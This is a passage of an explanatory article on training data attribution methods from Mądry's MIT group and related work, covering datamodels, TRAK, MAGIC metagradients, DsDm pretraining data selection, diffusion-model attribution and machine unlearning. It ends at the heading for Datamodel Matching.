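# Madry Lab's work after datamodels and TRAK: data selection, diffusion attribution, context attribution, component attribution and unlearning

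## Predicting how a model would behave if trained on different data

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that estimates how individual training examples affect what a trained model does. When a classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, the cause may be the network's design, the randomness in its training, or the thousands of images it learned from. Attribution deals with the images, and makes counterfactual claims about what the model would have done without a given example or group of examples. Anyone can check such a claim by deleting the examples and retraining, but each check requires another training run, so most of the field's work goes into predicting the result.

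Aleksander Mądry's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published two methods for making these predictions, datamodels in 2022 and TRAK in 2023. Five more papers followed between December 2023 and October 2024. All five are about how a model's output would change if something were removed, whether a training example, a piece of the network or a sentence of the prompt. In each case the researchers fit or estimate a simple function, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the output for any combination of removals.

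*The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, December 2023) traces images made by diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise from random static step by step, back to the training images that caused them. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, January 2024) selects pretraining text for language models by its predicted effect on the finished model. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, April 2024) introduces COAR, which divides a prediction among the network's internal parts. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, September 2024) attributes a language model's statements to sentences in its prompt. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, October 2024) introduces Datamodel Matching, which fine-tunes a trained model to behave as if chosen examples had been absent from its training.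 The first four papers came from MIT, and the fifth was joint work between MIT and Harvard researchers.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, gave the problem the form that the later papers inherit. Number the examples in a training set from 1 to d. Any subset then corresponds to a list of d zeros and ones, with a 1 for each example that is present. Now fix a training procedure and one input, say a test photograph. A datamodel for that photograph is a function that takes the list and returns a prediction of what a model would output on the photograph after training on the subset. It receives no information about what the examples contain, only which of them are there. The linear version is a weighted sum:

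predicted output = b + θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + … + θ_d v_d

Here vᵢ is the i-th entry of the list, θᵢ is the weight of example i, and b is a constant, the intercept.

For classifiers, Ilyas and colleagues predict the margin. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes, so it is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Recording only whether the classifier is right would discard its confidence and would be poorly suited to linear regression.

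Suppose a datamodel for a training set of four examples has intercept 0 and weights +0.6, +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1. For the full set, the predicted margin is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, a correct classification. Without the first two examples, the predicted margin is −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, a misclassification. Deleting only the third example would raise the predicted margin to 1.0, because its weight is negative. The predicted drop in margin from any deletion is the total weight of the deleted examples (0.9 for the first two), so the most damaging deletion of a given size can be found by sorting the weights.

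The weights come from regression. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, train a fresh model on each, and record its margin on the photograph. They then fit the weights that best reproduce those margins from the lists of zeros and ones. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. The same networks can be used for every test image, since each network can classify all of them. The regression also penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, on the assumption that a given prediction depends on few training examples. Without this penalty, a fit to all 300,000 networks predicted worse than a fit to 10,000 with a well-chosen penalty.

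The sum works surprisingly well given how many nonlinear steps training involves. On fresh random subsets, the predicted and true margins correlated at above 0.99. Deliberately chosen deletions are a harder test, since the random halves contain nothing like them. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, chosen by five different rules, and retrained. Predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a dataset of satellite images. Many predictions were also fragile. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images, chosen using the weights, was enough to make networks misclassify the test image.

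A linear datamodel sums the effects of individual training examples, so it cannot represent examples that substitute for one another. Suppose two training images are near copies, and a network gets the target right as long as it trains on at least one of them. Regression over random halves of the training set splits the credit evenly between the copies. The resulting datamodel correctly predicts the effect of deleting both, but it also predicts an effect from deleting just one, even though that changes nothing. Ilyas and colleagues expected some error from the linear form, and fitted separate datamodels on subsets of 10%, 20%, 50% and 75% of the data. Each subset size was better for predicting some deletions and worse for others.

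The amount of computation was the more serious obstacle. Training each network took 17 seconds on one data-centre processor, so training all 300,000 took about 59 processor-days, even with small images. The same method is infeasible for a large language model.

### TRAK and the linear datamodeling score

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) estimates datamodel weights from a few trained models. It replaces the neural network with a simpler model in which the effect of deleting an example has a known formula.

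1. Linearise the network. Near its trained parameters θ\*, approximate the output on an input z by a tangent: f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ\*) + ∇f(z; θ\*) · (θ − θ\*). The gradient ∇f(z; θ\*) lists how much the output would move with each parameter. In the approximation it acts as a set of features describing z, and training a classifier becomes a logistic regression on those features.
2. Project the gradients. Each has as many entries as the network has parameters, often many millions. Multiplying by a random matrix shrinks it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients.
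3. Solve the regression. Write φ(z) for the shrunken gradient of the input, φᵢ for that of training example i, and Φ for the table of all the φᵢ. The score of example i is φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to the example's correct label. This is a standard approximation to the effect of deleting one point from a logistic regression. An example scores high if its gradient points the same way as the input's, after a correction for directions that many examples share, and if the network has not already fitted it closely.
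4. Average over several trained networks, or checkpoints, to smooth out the randomness of training.

The first step, approximating the network with a linear model, makes the strongest assumption. To justify this, Georgiev and colleagues, who extended TRAK to diffusion models, cite work showing that at small learning rates gradient descent on a network follows nearly the same path as on the corresponding linear model. Engstrom and colleagues used the same estimator, adapted for text, to select training data.

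Researchers compare these methods using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw random subsets of the training set, train a model on each and record its output on the chosen input. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and true outputs. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. A method whose predictions are all ten times too large can still score 1, so a high LDS does not guarantee that a predicted drop of 0.9 will be 0.9. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute an LDS by deleting sentences from the model's context instead of examples from its training set, which requires no retraining.

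A more casual check is to see whether the top-scoring training images resemble the target. Georgiev and colleagues call visual similarity "not always reliable", and the datamodels experiments help explain why. Images with large datamodel weights tend to look like the target, but so would the results of a plain search for similar images, which contains no information about how the network trained. Ilyas and colleagues also tried choosing which training images to delete, in order to flip the model's predictions, by using distance in a pretrained network's feature space and two gradient-based scores. Flipping a fifth of the test images took more than 600 deletions per image with the best of these alternatives, compared with 40 with datamodels.

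### Exact gradients through training

Even TRAK leaves a large gap between prediction and outcome. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, work they did at MIT, attribute part of the gap to chance. Two networks that train on the same data from different random starting points end up different, and no function of the data can predict that difference. The expected squared error of any attribution method therefore splits in two:

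expected error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output across training runs

A better method can shrink only the first term, so datamodels and TRAK aim to predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. Ilyas and Engstrom instead predict how one particular model would have turned out with some training examples missing. In this setting, which they call single-model attribution, the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of chance are fixed. The variance term is then zero, so perfect prediction is possible in principle. Single-model attribution is also often more useful, since people usually want to explain the behaviour of a specific model.

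MAGIC uses the influence function, a classical statistical tool. Each training example has a weight, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. The influence function is the gradient of the trained model's output with respect to these weights, so it measures how the output would change if an example counted very slightly more or less. MAGIC extrapolates linearly from this gradient to estimate the effect of reducing a weight from 1 to 0, which gives another linear datamodel. The gradient has a closed form for linear regression but not for deep networks, where earlier methods approximated it and MAGIC computes it exactly.

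A metagradient is a gradient taken through the whole of training with respect to a choice made beforehand. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that makes metagradients practical to compute. The paper was a collaboration between MIT, Stanford and the University of Illinois, and its main aim was to improve training setups. The chain rule works backwards from the last training step to the first, and each step requires the optimiser's state at that moment, including all the model's parameters. Storing every state would take far too much memory, but if training is deterministic, one can recover any state by restarting from an earlier one.

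REPLAY splits a training run of T steps into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. Working from the last segment to the first, it re-runs each one and splits it into k smaller segments, repeating this until a segment is short enough to hold in memory. It differentiates through that segment, discards it and moves to the one before. Storage grows as O(k log_k T), and the computation is equivalent to 1 + log_k T training runs. For 1,000 steps and k = 10, log_k T is 3, so REPLAY stores on the order of 30 states instead of 1,000 and does the computation of four training runs.

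Even an exact gradient is of no help if it changes wildly between nearby points. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the output, a property that Engstrom and colleagues call metasmoothness. Standard training recipes often lack it, and their metagradients can even be infinite. Widening the network, scaling down the final layer's output and moving batch normalisation (a step that rescales intermediate values) ahead of the nonlinear functions all help, but they slightly reduce accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom offer a simpler workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. MAGIC then can't attribute the model's behaviour to the data from those first steps. In practice, MAGIC suits people who control the training run and can repeat it exactly, and is of little use to someone who has only the finished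 model.

Where it applies, MAGIC predicts the effects of removing training data much more accurately than earlier methods. After random deletions of 1% of CIFAR-10, its predictions had an average LDS of 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, the figure was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The Gemma experiment covered fine-tuning on instruction data, not pretraining. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, which a high LDS does not require. Some of the gap is probably because methods like TRAK aim to predict the behavior of the average model, while this test used a single model. MAGIC's advantage shrinks as more data is deleted, because its linear approximation becomes less accurate, and the error is noticeable when 20% of the data is removed.

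The bigger drawback is that each query, meaning each output to be explained, needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query, that is less compute than TRAK needs, since TRAK does most of its computation up front. Explaining all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take as much compute as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs.

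*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026), a Carnegie Mellon and Columbia paper co-authored by Ilyas, introduces a way to share REPLAY passes between queries. Differentiation is linear, so starting REPLAY from a weighted mixture of queries returns the same mixture of their influence scores. Fifty replays give 50 such mixtures, and the scores for each of 500 queries can be estimated by the combination of those 50 that matches them most closely. Finding the combination takes one additional forward pass through training per replay.

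The choice of mixtures depends on the goal. One method, MAGE, aims to reconstruct the whole table of scores as accurately as possible. On CIFAR-10, a quarter of the queries held over 99% of the total squared influence, so MAGE mostly fits the scores of that quarter. The LDS counts all queries equally, so a second method, SPELL, rescales the queries to give those with small influence scores as much weight as those with large ones.

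Using fewer replays makes SPELL much less accurate than MAGIC. With 500 CIFAR-10 queries and 1% deletions, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.34 from 50 replays and 0.45 from 100, while MAGIC reached 0.91 with all 500. For a small language model on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, the corresponding scores were 0.39 and 0.55 for SPELL and more than 0.99 for MAGIC. SPELL did better than random mixtures in every case, so its selection rule does improve accuracy. But Chen and colleagues compared SPELL only with other ways of using the same number of replays, so it remains open whether 50 replays would give more accurate predictions than TRAK with equal compute.

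## Training language models on selected data

A datamodel that can predict how a model would perform after training on any subset of the data can also help choose the subset. DsDm (dataset selection with datamodels) does this for the web text used to pretrain language models. Given a pool of candidate text, a fixed training procedure and a set of target tasks, Engstrom and colleagues look for the k examples that would give the trained model the lowest average loss on those tasks. An exact search would require training a model on every subset of size k, which is infeasible for any realistic pool.

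A linear datamodel reduces the search to sorting a list. Let θⱼᵢ be the estimated effect of candidate i on the loss at target example j, with n target examples in all. Averaging over the target examples gives each candidate a single weight:

wᵢ = (θ₁ᵢ + θ₂ᵢ + … + θₙᵢ) / n

The datamodel predicts the target loss for a subset as the sum of its members' weights plus a constant, so the best subset of size k is the k candidates with the lowest weights. Low weights are good here because the datamodel predicts loss, not the margin.

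Suppose DsDm can keep two of four documents and there are two target questions. The documents change the loss on the first question by −0.4, +0.1, −0.1 and 0, respectively, and on the second by 0, −0.3, −0.3 and +0.2. These changes average −0.2, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, so DsDm keeps the first and third documents, the two with the lowest averages. A linear datamodel cannot represent that one document makes another redundant, so DsDm tends to keep both of two near-identical documents or neither.

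### Selecting text for one task

Engstrom and colleagues selected data from the English part of C4, a widely used web crawl, which they split into about 217 million sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). They selected data separately for each of four target tasks. LAMBADA involves predicting the last word of a passage from a book, SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia excerpts, Jeopardy consists of trivia from the television quiz, and CS-Algorithms contains small computing problems such as checking whether brackets match. They used part of each task to guide the selection and the rest to test the models. For each selection, they trained a 125-million-parameter model on about 26 billion tokens, repeating the text when the selection was smaller than that.

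The researchers compared DsDm with random selection and with two methods that select text resembling the target task. The first, DSIR (Data Selection with Importance Resampling), samples documents so that short word sequences appear about as often as they do in the target task. The second, a quality classifier of the kind OpenAI used for GPT-3, learns to tell target text from ordinary web text and favours the documents most like the target.

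DsDm produced the best models on SQuAD, Jeopardy and CS-Algorithms, but on LAMBADA the similarity methods did about as well. Its small models did as well on the target tasks as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random data with ten times the compute. Smaller selections beat larger ones, as expected if the top-ranked text is the most useful. Training on the lowest-ranked text gave much worse models than training on random text.

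DSIR and the classifier did no better than random selection on SQuAD and CS-Algorithms, although a human editor would probably have preferred their selections. For SQuAD, DSIR picked encyclopaedic passages about the Greek Old Testament and the Soviet wartime command, while DsDm's picks included an advertisement for leather sofas and a garbled dictionary entry for "adventurer". These two DsDm picks look nothing like Wikipedia, but the advertisement contains a question and the dictionary entry contains a definition, so both somewhat resemble questions and answers. That resemblance does not reliably predict DsDm's rankings, since some of the text it ranked as most harmful for SQuAD also contained questions and answers. For Jeopardy and CS-Algorithms, much of the text DsDm ranked highest looked like nonsense.

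Engstrom and colleagues suggest that word statistics miss the way instructions define a task. LAMBADA, where the similarity methods did well, is the only one of the four tasks without instructions. This explanation is a conjecture from four tasks, but the broader finding that resemblance to the target was a poor predictor of usefulness is solid within its setting. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) discuss this result alongside later work in which the value of filtering depends on how long training runs. When models of up to 9 billion parameters train on a limited pool for many passes, unfiltered text eventually works better than the filtered selection.

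### Benchmarks outside the target set

Developers usually want a model that does well on tasks they have not specified in advance. To train such models, Engstrom and colleagues selected data for an equal mix of LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy, then tested the models on 15 other benchmarks. The models had 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed compute budget. For DSIR and the classifier, the researchers this time used the target sources that the methods' designers recommend, a mix of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. Neither method beat random selection, and neither did SemDeDup, which removes near-duplicates.

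DsDm raised the average accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 36.3% to 38.3%. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random data with twice the compute also reached 38.3%, which is why DsDm is called a twofold compute multiplier. The gains varied by category.

| Benchmark category (three benchmarks each) | Random data, 1.3B | DsDm, 1.3B | Random data, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 27.1% | 33.0% | 29.3% |
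| World knowledge | 29.7% | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8% | 54.4% | 56.4% |
| Language understanding | 61.2% | 60.5% | 63.1% |
| Symbolic problem solving | 9.0% | 9.4% | 7.2% |

All of DsDm's net gain comes from reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories closest to SQuAD and Jeopardy. Accuracy on NewsQA, which asks questions about news articles, rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, compared with 9.5% for the larger model. Average accuracy on the nine benchmarks in the other categories fell very slightly. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, dropped from 44.9% to 42.3%, while the larger model reached 50.1%. Small differences on single benchmarks mean little, since doubling the compute lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 54.9% to 53.4%.

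The benchmarks were therefore unseen in that none of their questions guided the selection, but the gains were mostly on tasks similar to the targets. Further runs with 760-million-parameter models support this interpretation. Targeting SQuAD alone helped reading comprehension most, while targeting Jeopardy alone helped world knowledge most. Targeting LAMBADA alone made world knowledge worse than training on random data did. Targeting all three gave the best overall accuracy, so a developer who wants broad ability needs broad targets and a good guess about how the model will be used.

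The choice of targets does not explain the whole gain. When Engstrom and colleagues gave DSIR and the classifier the same three target tasks, the resulting models still did no better than models trained on randomly selected data.

### What the selection costs

DsDm gets its weights from TRAK, which needs trained models and a gradient for every candidate sequence. Using the large model for this would mean training it before choosing its training data, so Engstrom and colleagues used four 125-million-parameter proxies. The compute needed for a gradient grows roughly in proportion to model size, so a gradient takes about 24 times as much compute for a 3-billion-parameter model as for a proxy, and about 1,400 times as much for a 175-billion-parameter model. They also point out that a developer can store the gradients and reuse them for new target tasks with almost no extra compute.

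Training the proxies took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, more than the 2.0 × 10²⁰ for the 1.3-billion-parameter run itself. Computing gradients for the whole pool took over twice as many operations as training the proxies, bringing the total for selection to roughly 9 × 10²⁰. Training the 1.8-billion-parameter model on random data would have taken 4.0 × 10²⁰. The twofold saving excludes the compute used for selection, which was greater than the amount saved at this scale. By this arithmetic, a single run on selected data would save as much compute as selection used at just under 3 billion parameters, provided that DsDm still halved the compute there. Engstrom and colleagues did not try to reduce the compute used for selection, and fewer or shorter-trained proxies might have sufficed.

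An independent comparison found a much smaller benefit. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, pretrained models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters on data selected from C4 by DsDm and several other methods, with LAMBADA as the only target. Over nine benchmarks, DsDm averaged 44.9% against 44.5% for random data at the smaller size, and 46.7% against 46.4% at the larger. These gains are smaller than the standard error on any one of the nine benchmarks. Selection added 69% to the compute of the smaller run and 25% to that of the larger.

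Yu and colleagues' method, MATES, did better, with 45.8% and 47.5%. It updates its data selection during training. Every 10,000 steps, it takes a sample of text, trains the current model for one step on each example separately and measures the change in loss on LAMBADA. A small language model learns to predict these changes from the text and then scores the whole pool for the next stage. In one test, scores from a fixed checkpoint had a correlation below 0.5 with the measured effects at later stages, while updated scores reached about 0.7. DsDm ranks the data only once, before training starts, so it cannot adjust when the effects of examples change.

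The comparison put DsDm at a disadvantage in two ways. It used LAMBADA as the only target, which had hurt world knowledge in the original experiments, and its nine benchmarks left out the four on which DsDm had gained most, including NewsQA. But MATES had the same target and benchmarks, so these disadvantages cannot explain why MATES did better. *BLISS* (2025), a later paper on data selection, takes its DsDm figures from the table in *MATES* and does not test DsDm again.

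Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should have to beat less compute-intensive selection methods at equal total compute, counting the compute used for attribution. They also argue that a ranking is useful only for the run it was computed for, whereas an explanation of why certain text helps could be turned into a filter that takes little compute to apply to other datasets. DsDm's odd selections suggest that such an explanation may be hard to find.

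### Small models choosing for large ones

The case for DsDm at large scale depends on whether small models respond to data the same way large ones do. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this by training models of various sizes on each of ten training datasets and measuring their loss on six test sets. Six of the training datasets came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and selection methods including DsDm produced the other four. If small models are good proxies, the datasets that give a small model a low loss should also give a large model a low loss.

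Proxies with 57 million parameters generally agreed closely with the 760-million-parameter reference model, although training them took 175 times less compute. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, the losses of some proxies tracked those of the reference model even though the proxies' accuracy was no better than chance. Loss reflects shifts in probability that are too small to change an answer.

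The agreement weakened with the smallest proxies, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute than the reference model. They still tracked the reference model on four test sets, but tracked it poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA. SQuAD is a DsDm target task and TriviaQA is closely related to Jeopardy, so the smallest proxies were less reliable near the tasks where DsDm helps most. Agreement was also less reliable for individual questions than for averages. Most HellaSwag questions showed a strong correlation between small and large models, but many SQuAD questions did not.

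Ranking ten whole datasets is also easier than ranking millions of passages. Khaddaj and colleagues tested the harder task by running DsDm with proxies of 125 million to 760 million parameters and training the 760-million-parameter model on each selection. All the selections, even those from the smallest proxy, clearly beat random data on SQuAD and LAMBADA, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used less than about a quarter of the reference model's training compute. The factor of 175 therefore does not carry over to selection.

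The factor also doesn't include the compute used for selection, most of which goes to calculating gradients for the pool. For a pool of 80 million sequences, Khaddaj and colleagues estimate 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations for one 125-million-parameter proxy, about six times the compute needed to train the 760-million-parameter reference model. The same selection would add only about 5% to the compute for training an 8-billion-parameter model. The added compute is relatively small only for models larger than any these studies trained on data selected by DsDm.

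A separate difficulty is that training settings can change which dataset looks best. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 ways of preparing pretraining data. In one pair, a slight increase in a 125-million-parameter model's learning rate, the size of its training steps, reversed the order of two versions of the same corpus. Their explanation starts from a single step with learning rate η:

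change in test loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²c

Here a measures how well the loss gradients on the training and test data align, and c measures the curvature of the loss along the step. With a small η, the dataset with the larger a lowers the test loss more. With a larger η, the curvature term can reverse the order.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training proxies at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. The proxies' ranking of the 23 datasets then correlated at more than 0.95 with the ranking by 1-billion-parameter models with settings tuned for each dataset. This is encouraging for small proxies in general, but the experiment ranked whole datasets and did not test DsDm's weights for single passages.

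### Choosing data by metagradient descent

DsDm computes its weights once, from models trained on a broad sample of the pool. Those weights may become inaccurate once the selection changes the training set. Engstrom and colleagues, in their 2025 work on metagradients, recompute the weights after every change to the selection. Their procedure assigns each example a count of how many times it appears in the training set, and improves the counts step by step.

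1. Start from a random selection and train a model on it.
2. At one chosen training step, add every candidate to the loss with a weight of zero. This leaves training unchanged but makes it possible to ask what a slightly larger weight would do.
3. Use REPLAY to compute the gradient of the final target loss with respect to these weights. A negative entry means that more of that example should lower the loss.
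4. Pick a random fraction of the examples. Raise the count by one where the entry is negative, and lower it by one, but never below zero, where it is positive.
5. Train again on the new selection and repeat.

Each step changes only a fraction of the counts because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes. Recomputing the gradient also lets an example's value depend on what is already in the training set. For example, once the selection contains enough of one kind of text, the gradient for adding more of it can turn positive.

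They tested metagradient descent on DataComp-small, a competition in which entrants select captioned images from a fixed pool and use the organisers' procedure to train CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text. The score is the model's average over 38 benchmarks. Metagradient descent took the lead after only a few rounds, and its gain over training on the whole pool was roughly twice that of EcoDatum, the previous leader. The target examples came from spare data for the benchmark tasks, such as ImageNet's training images, so the result applies to known tasks rather than general ability.

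They also selected instruction-tuning data for Gemma-2B from a pool of 270,679 examples. Training on the selected data gave slightly better results than training on the whole pool or on data chosen by LESS, an earlier method based on gradient similarity. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the model scored 36.7%, against 35.2% for both alternatives. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 42.5%, against 41.2% for the whole pool and 41.8% for LESS. The procedure showed signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because it adjusts a separate count for every example in the pool to suit a handful of target examples. Each round needs a pass back through a complete training run, and neither experiment pretrained a language model, so it remains unclear whether the method could replace DsDm for pretraining.

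*GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies metagradients to robotics, using attribution to decide which demonstrations to record next. Human operators record demonstrations by steering a robot by hand, which is laborious, and filtering out useless demonstrations afterwards cannot recover the effort spent on them. In *GUILD*, a vision–language model proposes tasks that resemble the intended job, and operators record a few demonstrations of each. MAGIC then estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's error on a small set of examples from the target setting. The operators record more demonstrations of the task with the best average score, and the process repeats. From time to time, the vision–language model receives the ranking and proposes new tasks.

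In simulation, GUILD matched or beat the best alternative on three target tasks. On a real robot with four target tasks, it beat training on the entire existing collection, even though that collection included data from the target environment. When operators could record any data GUILD selected, it improved average performance by about 25% over spreading the effort evenly across the vision–language model's proposals. Dass and colleagues also asked eight roboticists to plan data collection for the simulated tasks, and the average plan did worse than GUILD's and about as well as the even spread. The real-robot results come from 20 trials per policy, so the exact margins are uncertain. The robot setting suits MAGIC well because the researchers control the training run, the datasets are small, and each demonstration is much harder to obtain than a page of web text.

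## Deleting training data and comparing with retrained models

Data selection can succeed even when the predictions behind it are rough, since the selected data only has to produce a better model. Deleting data and retraining is a stricter test, because the retrained model has to change in the way the method predicted. Two of the Madry group's papers, one on diffusion models and one on unlearning, rely on this comparison with retrained models.

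### Tracing generated images to training data

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to its training images. It generates a picture in up to 1,000 steps, each of which removes part of the predicted noise. The step numbers count down, and the picture is finished at step 0.

Finishing the partly denoised image xₜ many times from any step t, with fresh randomness each time, gives a distribution of possible final images. This distribution is broad at the start and narrows to one image at step 0. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev and colleagues attribute the distribution at each step to the training data, rather than only the finished image. One reason is that computing a gradient through a single step takes only one backward pass.

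The other reason is that different features of an image form at different steps. For one generated image of a horse, the probability that the final image would show a horse rose steeply between about step 650 and step 500. The same training image can help at one step and hurt at another. When the model generated a red car on a grey background, a training photograph of a red car on grass had the highest score early on, as the car took shape, and the lowest later, possibly because of the grass. Scores from steps 500 or more apart were nearly uncorrelated, so a single score for the whole process would hide these changes.

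TRAK needs a single number as the model's output, but a diffusion model outputs an entire image. Tracking a gradient for every pixel would be infeasible. However, a training image affects the model only through the gradient of its loss, so Georgiev and colleagues keep one loss gradient per training image, averaged over several draws of noise. For the generated picture, they use a one-step estimate x̂ of the average final image, which takes one run of the network instead of hundreds. They would ideally attribute the probability of generating x̂, but its gradient takes too much computation. Instead they use the reconstruction loss:

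output at step t = Σⱼ ‖εⱼ − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ x̂ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) εⱼ, t)‖²

Here the εⱼ are 20 random draws of noise, ᾱₜ sets how much of the image remains visible at step t, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. A low loss means the model can easily restore the image, which is a rough proxy for a high probability of generating it.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs. To compute the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of each training set and trained five models on each half. They compared TRAK with two similarity rankings, one based on raw pixels and the other on CLIP. Pixel similarity was competitive on CIFAR-10, especially in the early stages of generation, but only TRAK was predictive at every step on both datasets.

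For each of 50 pictures per dataset, they also retrained models without the 200, 500 or 1,000 images that scored highest for that picture at step 400. To isolate the effect on nearby steps, they used the retrained model only between steps 400 and 300. Removing the images TRAK scored highest changed the distribution of final images more than removing the most similar images, however many were removed. In a further test covering the whole process, the researchers regenerated 60 CIFAR-10 pictures after deletion and compared them directly with the originals. They could do this because separately trained diffusion models produce nearly the same picture from the same starting noise. Removing TRAK's highest-scoring images had a substantial effect here too.

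At almost the same time, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) challenged the method in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*. They found that TRAK worked better with a gradient that its theory does not justify. Ordinary TRAK uses the gradient of the training loss, which is the squared gap between the predicted and true noise. Their variant, D-TRAK, uses the gradient of the squared size of the prediction alone. On finished CIFAR-10 images, D-TRAK reached an LDS of 0.16, against 0.10 for ordinary TRAK, 0.07 for the step-by-step method and 0.03 for pixel similarity. Zheng and colleagues expected the step-by-step method to score low, because its designers meant it for partly denoised images. D-TRAK's lead over ordinary TRAK is harder to reconcile with TRAK's theory, which supports the gradient that scored lower.

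Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) beat TRAK and D-TRAK on the LDS with a principled method in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*. Influence functions depend on the curvature of the training loss, which TRAK and D-TRAK approximate from projected gradients. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used a better approximation and the ordinary loss. Their method still had a systematic error. It often predicted that deleting a group of images would lower the loss on a generated picture, when deletion mostly raised it. With a large enough training set, the probability of generating a given picture also barely depended on which half of the data the model had trained on. They conclude that the method needs more work before anyone relies on its numbers in copyright cases.

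More recently, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, attributed the network's output instead of the loss. Their method estimates how much the output on noisy copies of a picture would change without a given training image. They tested it by deleting the 2% of training images ranked highest for each picture, retraining, and regenerating the picture from the same noise. The test score runs from 0.5, if the pictures change no more than after random deletions, to 1. On CIFAR-10 their method scored 0.84, compared with 0.67 for D-TRAK and 0.61 for CLIP similarity. When they switched their method back to the training loss, it scored 0.76.

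Liu and colleagues did not test the step-by-step method, but it uses the same kind of loss and had already performed worse than D-TRAK, so it is probably no longer a good choice for explaining finished images. It still appears as a baseline in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), which averages the method's scores over all steps and so removes the reversals that motivated it.

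MUCS had the highest CIFAR-10 score in the 2026 comparison, 0.87. It fine-tunes the model to forget a generated image, then measures how the loss on each training image has changed. MUCS thus uses unlearning to do attribution, while the Madry group had earlier used attribution to do unlearning.

### Unlearning and the missing targets

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples, called the forget set, from a trained model. These might be personal records that someone has a legal right to have erased, or data that an attacker has poisoned. Retraining from scratch on the remaining examples, called the retain set, removes their influence but takes a full training run for every request. Unlearning algorithms try to produce a similar model with much less computation, and researchers judge them by comparing their results with retrained models, called oracle models.

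Training further on the retain set has little effect, because the network already fits those examples and its predictions on the forget set barely change. Many algorithms therefore use gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to increase the loss on the forget set, but it is hard to know when to stop. An oracle would still recognise an ordinary photograph of a cat because it learned from other cats, so the loss on that photograph should hardly rise, while the loss on a photograph of a very unusual cat should rise a lot. Gradient ascent increases both losses, and nobody knows the right values without training the oracle.

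Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. They tracked individual images while running SCRUB, a leading unlearning algorithm. Many images reached roughly the right value and then overshot it, but at different times, so no single stopping point would have suited them all.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), an independent group, reached a similar conclusion in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. They point out that if the forget set is a random sample, an oracle should be about as accurate on it as on any other unseen data. They show that the two accuracies differ by at least ε with probability at most 2exp(−2|F|ε²), where |F| is the size of the forget set. With 1,000 images, a gap of five percentage points or more has a probability of at most about 1.3%. Driving accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy therefore moves the model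 away from the oracle. They also prove, for a simplified logistic regression, that combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can lead to a worse solution than leaving the model alone. Their criticism does not apply to methods that avoid ascent, such as the one in *Attribute-to-Delete*.

### Datamodel Matching

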